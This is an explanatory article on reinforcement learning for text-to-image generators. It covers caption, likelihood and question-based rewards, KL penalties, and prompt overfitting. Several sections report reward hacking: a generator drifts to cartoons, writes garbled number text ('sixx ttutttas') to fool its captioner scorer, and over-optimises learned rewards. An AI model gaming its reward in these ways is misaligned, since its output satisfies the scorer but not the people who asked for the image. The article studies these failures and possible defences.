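Nearly all the images became more cartoon-like or artistic during training with the caption reward, although neither the prompts nor the reward specified this. Black and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Pictures of animals doing human activities are more often drawings than photographs, so the generator may have been able to put a bear at a sink more easily in the style of similar scenes in its training data. Alternatively, LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, which would give them higher rewards.

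Hu and colleagues saw the same drift when they trained with CLIPScore, which didn't involve LLaVA or captions. All their sample images for the animal prompts turned into cartoons, and the backgrounds for the other kinds of prompt tended to become a single colour. Errors in how LLaVA interprets images therefore can't be the whole explanation. The result fits the idea that the generator's training data mostly showed such scenes as drawings, though CLIP might also give higher scores to simple pictures.

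Whatever the cause, the caption reward does nothing to prevent the drift. Recall barely falls if the caption begins "a cartoon dog", and it doesn't fall if the caption leaves out the style. As with Promptist's painted roof, an image can therefore get a nearly perfect score and still disappoint someone who wanted a photograph of a dog.

Hu and colleagues blame the way DDPO credits every denoising step with the final score. If the cartoons in a batch happen to match their prompts better, training reinforces the steps that made them cartoons along with the steps that put the bear at the sink. Their method, B²-DiffuRL, first trains only the last 14 of 20 denoising steps, then gradually adds the earlier ones. It also partly denoises an image, finishes it three times with different random draws, and trains on the best and worst results. Since the three versions usually have the same style, a difference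 in reward can't easily teach the generator to prefer one style over another.

They also measured how much the later steps matter. When the three images shared only the initial noise, 66% of the groups contained both a well-matched and a poorly matched image. The figure was still 29% when the images shared all but the last ten steps, and 8% when they shared all but the last two. So a good start can still end in a poor image, and DDPO would then penalise the early steps too.

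The measure of variety was a version of the inception score, which is higher when the images differ more from one another. On the animal prompts, DDPO lowered the score from 1.318 to 1.289, while B²-DiffuRL lowered it only to 1.313. B²-DiffuRL avoided about four-fifths of DDPO's drop on these prompts, but only about a third on prompts about coloured fruit and vegetables and a quarter on prompts about positions.

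### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Black and colleagues also trained the generator on prompts of the form "n animals", again with the caption reward. The generator learned to add text that loosely resembled the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. In their example, an image of eight turtles has the words "sixx ttutttas" above it. The text led LLaVA to treat the image as showing six turtles, so the image received a high reward. Text that makes a vision model misjudge an image is called a typographic attack, and this one arose from reinforcement learning without anyone designing it.

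A caption-based scorer is open to this because it compares the prompt with a caption rather than with the image itself, and many different images can lead to the same caption. If LLaVA writes "six turtles" both for a picture of six turtles and for a picture of eight turtles with a garbled label, the two pictures get the same reward. Training then favours whichever kind of picture the generator can produce more reliably. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was bad at both counting and spelling, but its spelling only had to be good enough for LLaVA, not for a person.

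The exploit could have started by accident, like the glossy turtle shells in the earlier example. One image in a batch might have had letter-like marks in the sky and a caption that happened to mention the right number. Training would then have favoured such marks, especially those that looked most like "six".

Recall makes the problem worse, because the exploit can work even if the captioner reads the text and counts the animals correctly. A more capable captioner would therefore not be enough to prevent it. For example, the caption "eight turtles under the words six turtles" may be an accurate description of the image, but it contains both words of the prompt "six turtles", so recall is close to 1. The accurate caption "eight turtles" for a picture without writing would score lower, because the closest match for "six" would be "eight".

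Black and colleagues give examples of this failure but do not report how often it happened. Generators trained on preference rewards have since also produced unrequested garbled text, so caption-based rewards are not the only cause.

According to The Decoder's *new method improves stable diffusion without training data*, DDPO eventually destroyed all meaningful image content in all four tasks. When the reward was a large file size, for example, the images turned into pure noise, which is hard to compress.

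### KL penalty or early stopping

Black and colleagues had no general way to prevent the images from deteriorating. They looked through the saved versions of each model and took their sample images from the last one before the deterioration began. This kind of early stopping works if someone checks the images and can see the damage.

The other remedy of the time was a KL penalty, which Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, studied at the same time as DDPO. Ideally, the penalty would measure how far the distribution of finished images has moved from that of the original generator. This is intractable for the same reason as the probability of a finished image. They proved that it is never larger than the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, and used that sum:

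objective = α × r(x₀, c) − β × Σ KL( p_θ ‖ p_pre )

where p_pre is the distribution that the original generator would use at the same step. Both distributions are normal and have the same spread, so each divergence is just the squared distance between their means, divided by 2σ².

Fan and colleagues tested the penalty by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the single prompt "A green colored rabbit", with ImageReward as the reward. Images from the model trained with the penalty had high reward and aesthetic scores, while some images from the model trained without it had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. One prompt and 50 images per model are weak evidence, but a larger run is consistent with this result. Training with the penalty on 104 COCO captions raised the average ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.55, while the aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.39 to 5.43.

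Black and colleagues then trained a single model on Fan and colleagues' four test prompts, using ImageReward without any penalty. DDPO scored higher than the published results for DPOK. But for the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score, which was not part of the reward, began to drop within 25,000 reward queries. Black and colleagues regard the over-optimisation as neither severe nor unreasonably fast, and the images at 20,000 queries still looked good. Because the reward was ImageReward, this result is not evidence about captions in particular, but it gives an idea of how little training it can take before a generator starts to overfit to its scorer.

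Does the penalty do anything that stopping early would not? Black and colleagues doubted it, on the strength of experiments with language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained a language model to maximise a learned reward, and used a larger reward model in place of human judges to measure the true quality of its answers. As the trained model moved away from its starting point, the true score first rose and then fell, approximately following

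true score = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for instance, the score would peak at a distance of about 2.7 and return to zero at about 7.4.

Runs with different KL penalties all followed the same curve of true score against KL distance. A penalty made the true score settle at an earlier point on the curve, the same result as stopping the run there. At a given distance, a penalised model got a higher score from the reward it was trained on, but its true score was no better. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend heavily on their training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets the higher training reward as a sign that the penalised model has learned different behaviour, even if that behaviour is no better on average.

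For image generators, later evidence supports using a KL penalty. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards (GenEval, the legibility of text in the image, and PickScore), each with and without the penalty. With a suitable penalty, the model took longer to train but reached the same high reward as without one, and it kept its image quality. Without the penalty, image quality and variety declined sharply. *Flow-GRPO* concludes that the penalty is "not empirically equivalent to early stopping".

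The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. Gao and colleagues compared models at the same distance from the starting model, while *Flow-GRPO* compared them at the same reward. A penalised model reaches a given reward while staying closer to the starting model. If the unpenalised model is already past the peak of the curve at that reward, the penalised one will be better, even though both follow the same curve. This matters to a developer who wants a particular GenEval score rather than whatever score the model has when its images start to deteriorate.

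Neither a KL penalty nor early stopping specifically targets the written number. A KL penalty discourages movement in any direction, and adding some letters above the turtles may well take less movement than learning to count. Gao and colleagues note that small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Early stopping helps only if the correct counts appear before the writing does. Black and colleagues did not test a penalty on the counting prompts, and Fan and colleagues did not use a captioner, so it is unknown whether a penalty would have prevented "sixx ttutttas".

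### Noise in the caption reward

The caption reward's scores are also noisy. Hu and colleagues made 768 pairs of images that shared the first 19 of 20 denoising steps and differed only in the last. People can't tell the images in a pair apart, so both should receive nearly the same score. The difference in CLIPScore was below 0.01 for almost every pair, but the difference in caption reward was larger than that for many pairs.

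Training raised the average caption score by only 0.01 to 0.03, so a difference of 0.01 from noise in a single comparison can be as large as the whole improvement. The noise probably comes from the written caption. An invisible change in a few pixels can make LLaVA choose a different word, which may then change the rest of the sentence.

Random errors of this kind average out over many images, and DDPO improved its generator despite them. But they slow training, and dividing by the standard deviation can amplify them, as in GRPO. PromptEcho (2026) uses caption likelihood as the reward instead of relying on written captions.

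Hu and colleagues recommend CLIPScore instead. It is also faster. On eight consumer GPUs, a run with 25,600 rewards took about 36 hours with CLIPScore and 80 hours with captions. However, a stable scorer isn't necessarily accurate. A program that gave every image a score of 0.5 would be perfectly stable and completely useless. CLIPScore may be good enough for the animal prompts, which combine an animal and an activity in one picture, but it did badly on counting in Ghosh and colleagues' tests, so it would be a poor choice for a prompt like "six turtles".

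### Asking questions instead

Black and colleagues had suggested replacing their general question with more specific ones, perhaps written by a language model. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this for simple line drawings in *StableSketcher*. They argue that a caption keeps an image's overall meaning but drops the fine detail, so comparing it with the prompt can't check each part of the request. For example, one of their prompts describes a pineapple whose crown has three layers, and a caption is unlikely to mention the layers.

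Their reward follows TIFA, with a vision-language model called mPLUG answering the questions:

R = 0.5 × share correct about the object + 0.5 × share correct about the style

For a drawing of a fish, a question about the object might be "How many lines are on the fish?" and a question about the style "Is the background white?" If the generated image gives the right answer to one of two object questions and to both style questions, the reward is 0.75. Unlike recall, the style questions can penalise colour, shading or a busy background even when the object is correct.

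The reward is reliable only if mPLUG answers the questions about the drawings correctly. Before any extra training, it answered 61% of them correctly, which Park and colleagues considered too unreliable. They trained it on their own collection of drawings and questions, including examples in the wrong style, and raised its accuracy to 89%.

They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO. The reward rose from 0.77 to 0.85 for one sample prompt and from 0.59 to 0.82 for another. For a third prompt, they used the old BERTScore reward, which barely changed. The prompts were different, so this is an illustration, not a controlled comparison. The supervised training before DDPO gives a better indication that BERTScore misses detail. The average share of correct answers rose from 0.59 to 0.68 during that training, while the BERTScore stayed at 0.88 or 0.89.

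Forty-six people also ranked the drawings of five models, with 1 as the best rank. For faithfulness to the prompt, the final model had an average rank of 1.7, compared with 2.2 for the same model before reinforcement learning. Neither Black and colleagues nor most of the rewriter studies can show that people saw an improvement from their own rewards. The comparison supports training with questions, but it did not include a model trained on captions, so it does not show how much better questions are than captions. The turtle exploit could also still work with questions, since a model asked how many lines are on the fish might read the answer from a number written next to the fish.

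## PromptEcho: scoring an image by how likely the prompt is as its caption

DDPO's caption reward can lose details, such as the number of turtles, when the captioner describes the image. *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, April 2026) skips the written description and uses the probability that the captioner assigns to the prompt as a caption for the image. Liu, He and colleagues used this reward to train two recent generators, Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2512 (a newer version of Qwen-Image), to follow prompts better, without human labels or training a scorer.

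### The reward formula

A captioner assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a caption, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. PromptEcho always adds the prompt's next token, whatever the captioner would have written, and records its probability. The reward is the average of the logarithms:

R(x, c) = (1 / n) × Σ log p( c_t | c₁ … c_{t−1}, x, q )

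Here x is the image, c is the prompt, n is its length in tokens, c_t is its token at position t, and q is the fixed request "Describe this image in detail." The captioner is Qwen3-VL-32B, a frozen vision-language model with 32 billion parameters. Its initial training maximised the same quantity, so the reward should draw directly on what the model learned about matching words to pictures.

Suppose the prompt is "the six turtles" and each word is one token. For a picture of six turtles, the captioner might assign the words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The last is only 0.5 because "tortoises" or "green" would also have been reasonable after "six". The logarithms are about −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, and their average is −0.34. If the picture shows eight turtles instead, the probability of "six" might drop to 0.1 while the others stay the same, which lowers the average to −1.03.

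One pass through the network gives all the probabilities, because the program already has the whole prompt. No words are chosen at random, so the same image always gets the same score. An invisible change in a few pixels should also matter less than it did for DDPO's captions, since it can shift the probabilities slightly but can't produce a different description. *Read It Back* (July 2026) uses the same average as its reward.

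### What the comparison within a group removes

A prompt can be improbable for reasons that have nothing to do with the image. Few captions mention a dolphin on a bicycle, so those words score badly even next to a perfect picture of one. Leaving aside the division by n, the reward splits into two parts:

log p(c | x, q) = log p(c | q) + log [ p(c | x, q) / p(c | q) ]

The first part of the score is how likely the prompt is without an image, and the second is how much the image raises or lowers that likelihood. All the images in a group share one prompt, so the first part is the same for each of them, and subtracting the group's average removes it. If two pictures of a dog on a sofa score −0.9 and −1.1, and two pictures of the dolphin score −2.9 and −3.1, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1 in both groups.

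Predictable words cancel for the same reason. After "the Eiffel", the next word is almost certainly "Tower", whatever the picture shows, so "Tower" adds nearly the same amount to every image's score. A mistake therefore usually lowers an image's score only once. If a long prompt mentions "six turtles" and later adds that "all six face the sea", the captioner can predict the second "six" from the earlier text, so its probability stays high even if the picture shows eight.

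In a long prompt, one wrong detail has little weight. If the prompt has 300 tokens, a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 in the probability of "six" lowers the average log-probability by about 0.007. A picture with the wrong count can still score higher than one with the right count if it makes the other words very slightly more likely, for instance because it is sharper. PromptEcho subtracts the group's average score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't inflate tiny differences as GRPO does. The count has the same weight relative to the rest of the prompt under either formula.

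### Prompts written by the scorer

Liu and colleagues collected about 100,000 images and had Qwen3-VL-32B describe each one, usually in 200 to 400 words. They used these captions as the training prompts and did not use the original images again. They wrote the prompts and scored the generated images with the same model and the same request, because captioners differ in phrasing and in what they mention first.

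These long prompts probably helped prevent a drift to cartoons like the one in DDPO, whose short prompts left the style open. A caption of several hundred words normally describes colours, textures and lighting, so a change from photograph to cartoon would make many of its tokens less likely. This protection comes from the prompts rather than the formula, so it could be much weaker in a run with short prompts.

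Each round of training used 32 prompts with eight images per prompt. On 32 H20 GPUs, training took about 100 hours for Z-Image and 200 for Qwen-Image-2512.

### Advantage weighted matching

For the updates, Liu and colleagues chose advantage weighted matching (AWM), a method that Xue, Ge and colleagues introduced in *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025). It reuses the way a flow generator first learns to make images. In that initial training, a program mixes a clean picture x₀ with random noise ε,

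x_t = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × ε

and the network learns to predict the velocity ε − x₀, which leads from the picture to the noise. Generation follows the velocity backwards. AWM does the same with the generator's own images and multiplies the error by the advantage A:

loss = A × ‖ v(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

where v is the network's prediction. Suppose that the correct velocity for one of the numbers making up the image is 1.0 and the network predicts 0.8. The squared error is 0.04. If the image has an advantage of +0.5, the loss is 0.02, and training reduces it by moving the prediction towards 1.0, which makes similar images more likely. If the advantage is −0.5, the loss is −0.02, and training reduces it by moving the prediction further from 1.0.

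DDPO instead trains each denoising step on the next image, which still contains random noise. Xue and colleagues proved that, apart from errors due to the finite number of steps, this target leads on average to the same solution as the clean picture. But the leftover noise makes individual updates less reliable, so training takes longer. AWM also avoids the randomness that GRPO has to add to a flow generator's steps. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX, AWM reached about the same scores as Flow-GRPO with roughly 7 to 35 times less computing.

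### PromptEcho's results

Liu and colleagues held out 2,000 of their captions as a test set, DenseAlignBench. Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared images from the original and trained generators and chose the one that followed the caption better. For Z-Image, the trained version won 61.5% of the comparisons and lost 34.7%, a net win rate of +26.8 points. For Qwen-Image-2512, it won 53.3% and lost 37.0%, a net win rate of +16.2 points when calculated before rounding.

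Gemini comes from a different developer than the Qwen captioner, so it could catch errors that the captioner missed. The captions were less independent because they had the same source and writer as the training prompts, so part of the advantage could come from the generator adapting to Qwen's way of describing a scene. The researchers also instructed Gemini to ignore aesthetics and realism, so a trained generator could have won even if its images became uglier or less realistic. They report no human ratings.

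GenEval is a better test of whether the improvement carries over to other prompts, because it uses short template prompts and its object detector was not used in training.

| Generator | Counting | Position | Colours of two objects | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z-Image | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Z-Image with PromptEcho | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
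| Qwen-Image-2512 with PromptEcho | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The gains are largest on the skills where generators are weakest, even though the reward gives little weight to any single detail. The generators may have learned these skills because each long caption contains many such details.

The absolute scores are hard to compare with those in other papers. Jiao and colleagues measured 0.87 for the original Qwen-Image with plain prompts, and Kamath and colleagues measured 81.4%. Both are higher than Qwen-Image-2512 scored here, even after training. The model version differs, and the image settings may too. Liu and colleagues used the same settings for their baselines and trained generators, so the gains are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

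TIIFBench tests instruction following with short and long versions of its prompts. Z-Image gained 3.6 points on the short versions and 5.8 on the long ones, while Qwen-Image-2512 gained 0.6 and 3.2. This suggests that training on long captions helps most when the user's prompt is also long. But on DPG-Bench, which also uses long prompts, Z-Image gained only 1.0 point and Qwen-Image-2512 only 0.2.

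### Asking the same model for a score

Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which Qwen3-VL-32B writes a score for how well the image matches the prompt. They tested this on Z-Image with everything else unchanged, and separately repeated PromptEcho with the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Reward | Net win rate | GenEval | TIIFBench, short | TIIFBench, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | 0.75 | 84.9 | 83.2 |
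| Likelihood, 32B captioner | +26.8 | 0.82 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Likelihood, 8B captioner | +18.3 | 0.77 | 89.1 | 87.7 |
| Written score, 32B model | −3.3 | 0.76 | 82.4 | 84.6 |

Training on the written score brought almost no benefit. Liu and colleagues explain that the model often gave every image in a group the same score, which makes all the advantages zero. When Gemini compared the trained generators with the untrained one, 40.8% of the comparisons were ties for the written score, against 3.8% for PromptEcho. This fits the explanation, since it suggests that training on the written score changed the generator very little.

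The experiment doesn't include VQAScore, which would have been a stronger baseline because its score, the probability of a "yes", is also continuous and needs no written answer. The results are therefore good evidence against coarse written scores, but they don't establish that likelihood is better than a well-designed question.

The larger captioner did better on everything except short TIIFBench prompts. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reward will improve as captioners do. However, the 32B model wrote the captions for both runs, so the 8B model was scoring text in another model's style. This mismatch should have hurt the 8B model, according to the researchers' own argument for using one model in both roles. A run in which the 8B model scored its own captions would separate the effects of size and style.

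### Writing the prompt into the image

The generator trained with DDPO learned to write "six" above a group of turtles instead of drawing six turtles. A likelihood reward could be open to the same exploit, but Liu and colleagues do not report testing for it. If a picture of eight turtles contains the words "six turtles", the captioner may well assign "six" a higher probability.

Another experiment in the paper shows that both models can do this. It replaced the request for a description with a request to list all the marketing text in a shop poster, and replaced the prompt with the text the poster was supposed to contain. After training, the share of posters with every character correct rose from 68% to 75%. The reward therefore depends on what the captioner reads in an image, and a modern generator can learn to write text that increases the reward. Here the user wanted the lettering, but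 the same mechanism could reward lettering that nobody requested.

Still, the exploit raises the reward less here than it did under DDPO. In a prompt of several hundred words, raising the probability of one number hardly changes the average, and writing out the whole prompt legibly would be very hard. Extra content can also lower the score, which it couldn't do under DDPO's recall measure. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so if the captioner is likely to mention a sign or a rainbow at some point, less probability remains for the word that the prompt has there. This penalty is limited because it applies only where a mention would be natural, and the score ignores anything the captioner would have described after the prompt's last word.

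The published results contain some indirect evidence. GenEval's detector counts objects, so written numbers can't explain the rise in counting scores. Gemini was also instructed to look for elements that the prompt didn't mention, so the trained generators should have won less often if they frequently added stray lettering. Researchers could check this directly with little effort by running a text detector on images from before and after training, using prompts that ask for no lettering. They could also paste the right number onto pictures with the wrong count and measure how much the reward rises.

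### Rewarding images that answer questions

CapRL-T2I tests the image with multiple-choice questions. It is a short experiment at the end of *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, June 2026), which is mainly about training captioners. *CapRL++* rewards a caption if a language model can answer questions about the picture from the caption alone. CapRL-T2I reverses this by having Gemini 3 Flash write questions about the prompt and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B answer them from the generated image alone. The reward is the share of correct answers.

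For "six turtles on a beach", a question might be how many turtles there are, with four, six, eight and ten as the options. If there are five questions, a wrong count lowers the reward by 0.2 out of a possible 1.0, a far larger share than it would under PromptEcho with a long prompt. But the question-based reward doesn't measure anything the questions leave out, while PromptEcho covers every word of the prompt.

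A model can guess the answers to some questions, just as it can predict some words in a prompt. To remove such questions, Yang and colleagues had a language model attempt each one with and without the prompt, and kept only those it got right with the prompt and wrong without it.

On UniGenBench, a benchmark of instruction following, CapRL-T2I raised FLUX.1-dev from 59.92 to 71.77 and the newer FLUX.2 Klein 9B from 78.59 to 80.86. But Yang and colleagues made their training prompts by expanding UniGenBench's own prompts to about 100 tokens, so the generators were trained on longer versions of the test prompts. The gains could be partly specific to those subjects, and Yang and colleagues report no result on an unrelated benchmark, as PromptEcho does on GenEval. FLUX.1-dev improved especially at drawing requested text, from 34.48 to 50.29. Yang and colleagues don't mention checking for unrequested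 text, which could give away an answer to Qwen3-VL-8B just as it could raise the prompt's likelihood under PromptEcho.

Their work on captioners is further evidence against written scores. When UnifiedReward, a model trained to judge images and text, scored the captions, the captioner learned to write less and less until it produced only ":description". When Qwen2.5-VL-3B was the judge, the captions became long and only loosely related to the picture. The question-based reward worked better than either, but without a length penalty, video captions kept growing to cover more possible questions, and over 30% reached the length limit.

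### Cycle consistency

DDPO's caption reward is a form of cycle-consistency scoring. A generator makes an image from a prompt, a captioner describes the image, and the score is the similarity between the description and the prompt. In *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how well such scores predict which of two images people prefer. They used LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the images and SBERT, a model that measures similarity in meaning, to compare the descriptions with the prompts.

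The raw scores agreed with human choices 60.5% of the time on HPDv2, 59.8% on Pick-a-Pic and 54.5% on ImageReward's data, where guessing would give 50%. Bahng and colleagues then used cycle scores to label 468,000 pairs of images and trained a small model, CycleReward, to predict the labels. CycleReward agreed with people more often than the raw scores did, at 68.3%, 66.2% and 60.2% on the same three datasets. One plausible reason is that errors in individual captions partly average out over so many pairs.

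These figures help explain why DDPO needed so many images to learn from captions, since a single comparison carried little information. They don't show how well the captions measured prompt following, because human choices also depend on beauty. Liu and colleagues don't report the same test for PromptEcho, so we can't directly compare likelihood and cycle consistency as predictors of human choices.

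The cycle can also train the captioner. In *CycleCap* (Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2026), a captioner describes a photograph, a frozen generator draws a new picture from the description, and the captioner's reward is the similarity between the two pictures. This training improved four captioners on tests of detail and accuracy. It is an open question whether captioners trained this way would also give better rewards to generators.

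### Does visual reasoning make a better judge?

PromptEcho uses its captioner without further training, while scorers such as HPSv3 start from a similar model and train it further on human preferences. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, found that this further training damages the model's ability to check an image. By "visual reasoning" they mean matching colours and other attributes to the right objects, recognising positions and counting, not writing out a chain of thought.

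Their tests pair one image with a correct and an incorrect description, and the scorer passes if it gives the correct one the higher score, so guessing would pass 50% of the time. They used the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a scorer without preference training. Its score was the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the picture is a good image of the description.

| Scorer | Human preferences | Composition (Winoground) | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CV-Count) |
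| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

HPSv3 is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after further training on human preferences. It gained about 10 points at predicting people's choices but lost between 8 and 17 points on the other three tests in the table. The older scorers did barely better than guessing on position and counting, which may help explain why so many systems trained on them produced attractive images with the wrong contents.

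Su and colleagues think the training data cause this problem. Two images for one prompt usually differ in beauty as well as accuracy, so a scorer can learn to predict the choice from beauty alone. They tried several ways of changing the model less during training, but these either failed to preserve its visual reasoning or made it worse at predicting preferences. They succeeded by adding about 37,000 pairs that have the same image but different prompts. For instance, one prompt might specify one more object than the other. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture predicted 66.3% of human choices, about as many as HPSv3, and did much better on the visual tests than the scorers trained only on preferences.

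The researchers also used their scorer as the reward for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and another generator, SANA, on ordinary user prompts. GenEval results were on average 5.5% better than with the other scorers. In one example, the prompt asked for a flat vector logo on a white background, but the generator trained with HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background.

Their explanation also points to a possible weakness in PromptEcho. They split a reward into

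r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

where a(x) is the average score of image x over all prompts and m(x, c) is the remainder, which depends on the match. Comparing two prompts for one image cancels a(x). Reinforcement learning compares several images for one prompt, so a(x) remains. In PromptEcho, a(x) is high for an image that makes captions in general more probable. If clear, conventional pictures have this effect, training will favour them even when they match the prompt no better. Subtracting the image's average score on a few unrelated prompts would remove most of this bias, at the price of a few more passes through the captioner.

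The study supports using a captioner that hasn't had preference training, but it leaves open whether a judge should reason step by step before scoring. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring in a single pass rules out such reasoning, which may limit PromptEcho on complex prompts. Counting is one example. Even Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored the wrong number higher in almost 30% of the CV-Count pairs, and a model that listed the turtles one by one might do better.

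## PromptRL: training the rewriter and the generator together

RePrompt and SCOPE train a rewriter for a frozen generator, while DDPO and PromptEcho train a generator without a rewriter. *PromptRL*, from February 2026, trains both at once. Its rewriter is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, and its generator is the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev. Joint training is meant to fix two problems with training a generator alone. Recent generators make nearly the same image every time for a given prompt, which leaves little to learn from, and a trained generator may do worse when someone rewords the prompt. PromptRL updates its generator with Flow-GRPO, an earlier method that made GRPO usable for flow generators.

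### Adding randomness to a flow generator

A standard flow generator has no randomness after the initial noise, but GRPO needs steps whose probability is easy to calculate, and it needs the generator to try alternatives. *Flow-GRPO* meets both needs by adding fresh noise at every step:

next image = x + [ v + (σ² / 2t) × (x + (1 − t) × v) ] × Δt + σ × √|Δt| × ε

Here x is the current image, v is the velocity the network computes, and ε is the fresh noise. The time t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image), so its change Δt is negative. The amount of noise is σ = a × √(t / (1 − t)), where the developer chooses the constant a.

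The expression x + (1 − t) × v is the network's estimate of the noise that the image started from. The rule subtracts a little of this old noise to offset the fresh noise it adds. In theory, the images at each point in the process then have the same distribution as in ordinary generation. With 40 steps, pictures made with and without fresh noise were visually indistinguishable in quality.

Suppose that at t = 0.5, one number in the image is 0.6 and its velocity is 0.4. With Δt = −0.1, the ordinary rule gives 0.56. The estimated noise is 0.8, and if a is 0.7, σ is also 0.7. The new rule then draws the next value from a normal distribution with a mean of about 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.22. A program can calculate the probability of the draw as in DDPO.

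The best value of a was about 0.7. At 0.1 the generator explored too little and learned slowly, while far too much noise ruined the images, so every reward was zero. The training images took 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast. They had blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts written by GenEval's own scripts, after removing those that matched the test prompts. The reward gave partial credit. For counting, it was

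1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

so a picture of five giraffes earned 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, and the score for position from 0.24 to 0.99.

The damage from leaving out the KL penalty depended on the reward. With the GenEval reward, the images' score on DeQA, which measures visible distortion, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. When training included the penalty, it fell only to 4.01. With PickScore, the images still looked good, but they converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures.

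### Too little variety to learn from

FLUX.1-dev's images for the same prompt vary little to begin with. PromptRL reports a similarity of 0.92 to 0.93 between them, where identical images would score 1. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and weaker generator, scored between 0.58 and 0.72.

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. Suppose a generator gets a difficult prompt right 5% of the time, and the scorer gives 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one. If eight images vary independently, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If all eight are nearly identical, the chance is 5%, and even then they all get the same reward.

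A preference scorer often gives similar images scores that are close but rarely identical, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation mostly magnifies noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage". *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also blames this division for reward hacking. It changes the update rule so that large advantages count more than proportionally and small, noisy ones count less.

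PromptRL keeps the division and tries to make the images more varied. "A bench left of a bear" and "a bear standing to the right of a wooden park bench" describe the same arrangement, but the generator may draw them differently. A group with several wordings is therefore more likely to contain both good and bad images.

High similarity isn't always a problem, however. Eight pictures can look alike because all of them are correct, which leaves little to learn. They can also have nearly the same layout but receive different rewards because only one has the right number of giraffes. The similarity figures show that FLUX.1-dev explores less than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the share of groups with unequal rewards would measure more directly how much GRPO can learn.

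### Rewording the test prompts

The researchers also tested two trained generators on paraphrased GenEval prompts, one from Flow-GRPO and one from *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trains on finished images instead of individual denoising steps. They compared both with Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) without any reinforcement learning.

| Generator | Original wording | Paraphrased | Change |
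| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 | −0.11 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | 0.77 | −0.11 |
| SD3, untrained | 0.58 | 0.63 | +0.05 |

The *PromptRL* paper concludes that the trained generators had memorised the wording of their training prompts. This prompt overfitting is plausible because GenEval's scripts use a few fixed templates and the reward did not encourage the generators to handle other phrasings.

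Another possibility is that some paraphrases changed the request. If a language model turns "four giraffes" into "a small herd of giraffes", a generator that draws five has followed its prompt but fails the test. Rewriters such as Promptist have made this kind of mistake. *PE-OPSD* (2026), which teaches generators to work without a rewriter, uses a second model to discard GPT-written expansions that change or omit counts, objects, attributes or spatial relations.

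SD3's rise can still be consistent with this explanation, even though altered requests should have hurt it too, because SD3 had much more to gain from clearer wording. Suppose that 12% of the paraphrases changed the request and that the resulting images always failed. If the trained generators did as well as before on the other 88%, Flow-GRPO would score 0.92 × 0.88 = 0.81 and DiffusionNFT 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77, which match the measured scores. SD3 could still reach 0.63 by scoring 0.72 on that 88%. This is plausible because PromptRL's own rewriter raised SD3's score from 0.58 to 0.77.

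SD3's result therefore shows that the paraphrases were generally usable, but not that they were all faithful. Still, 12% would be a high error rate for a modern language model on prompts as short as GenEval's, so paraphrases that changed the request probably explain only part of the drop. Rewriting also tends to help generators that haven't had this kind of training. When *Everything in Its Place* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite prompts about spatial arrangements, every generator tested improved. But the Z-Image rewriter lowered SD3's GenEval score, so a drop after rewording doesn't by itself prove overfitting.

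SD3 is also an imperfect comparison because both trained generators started from a different model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Testing that model on the same paraphrases would show how much of the change came from training. A filter like the one in *PE-OPSD* could first remove paraphrases that changed the request.

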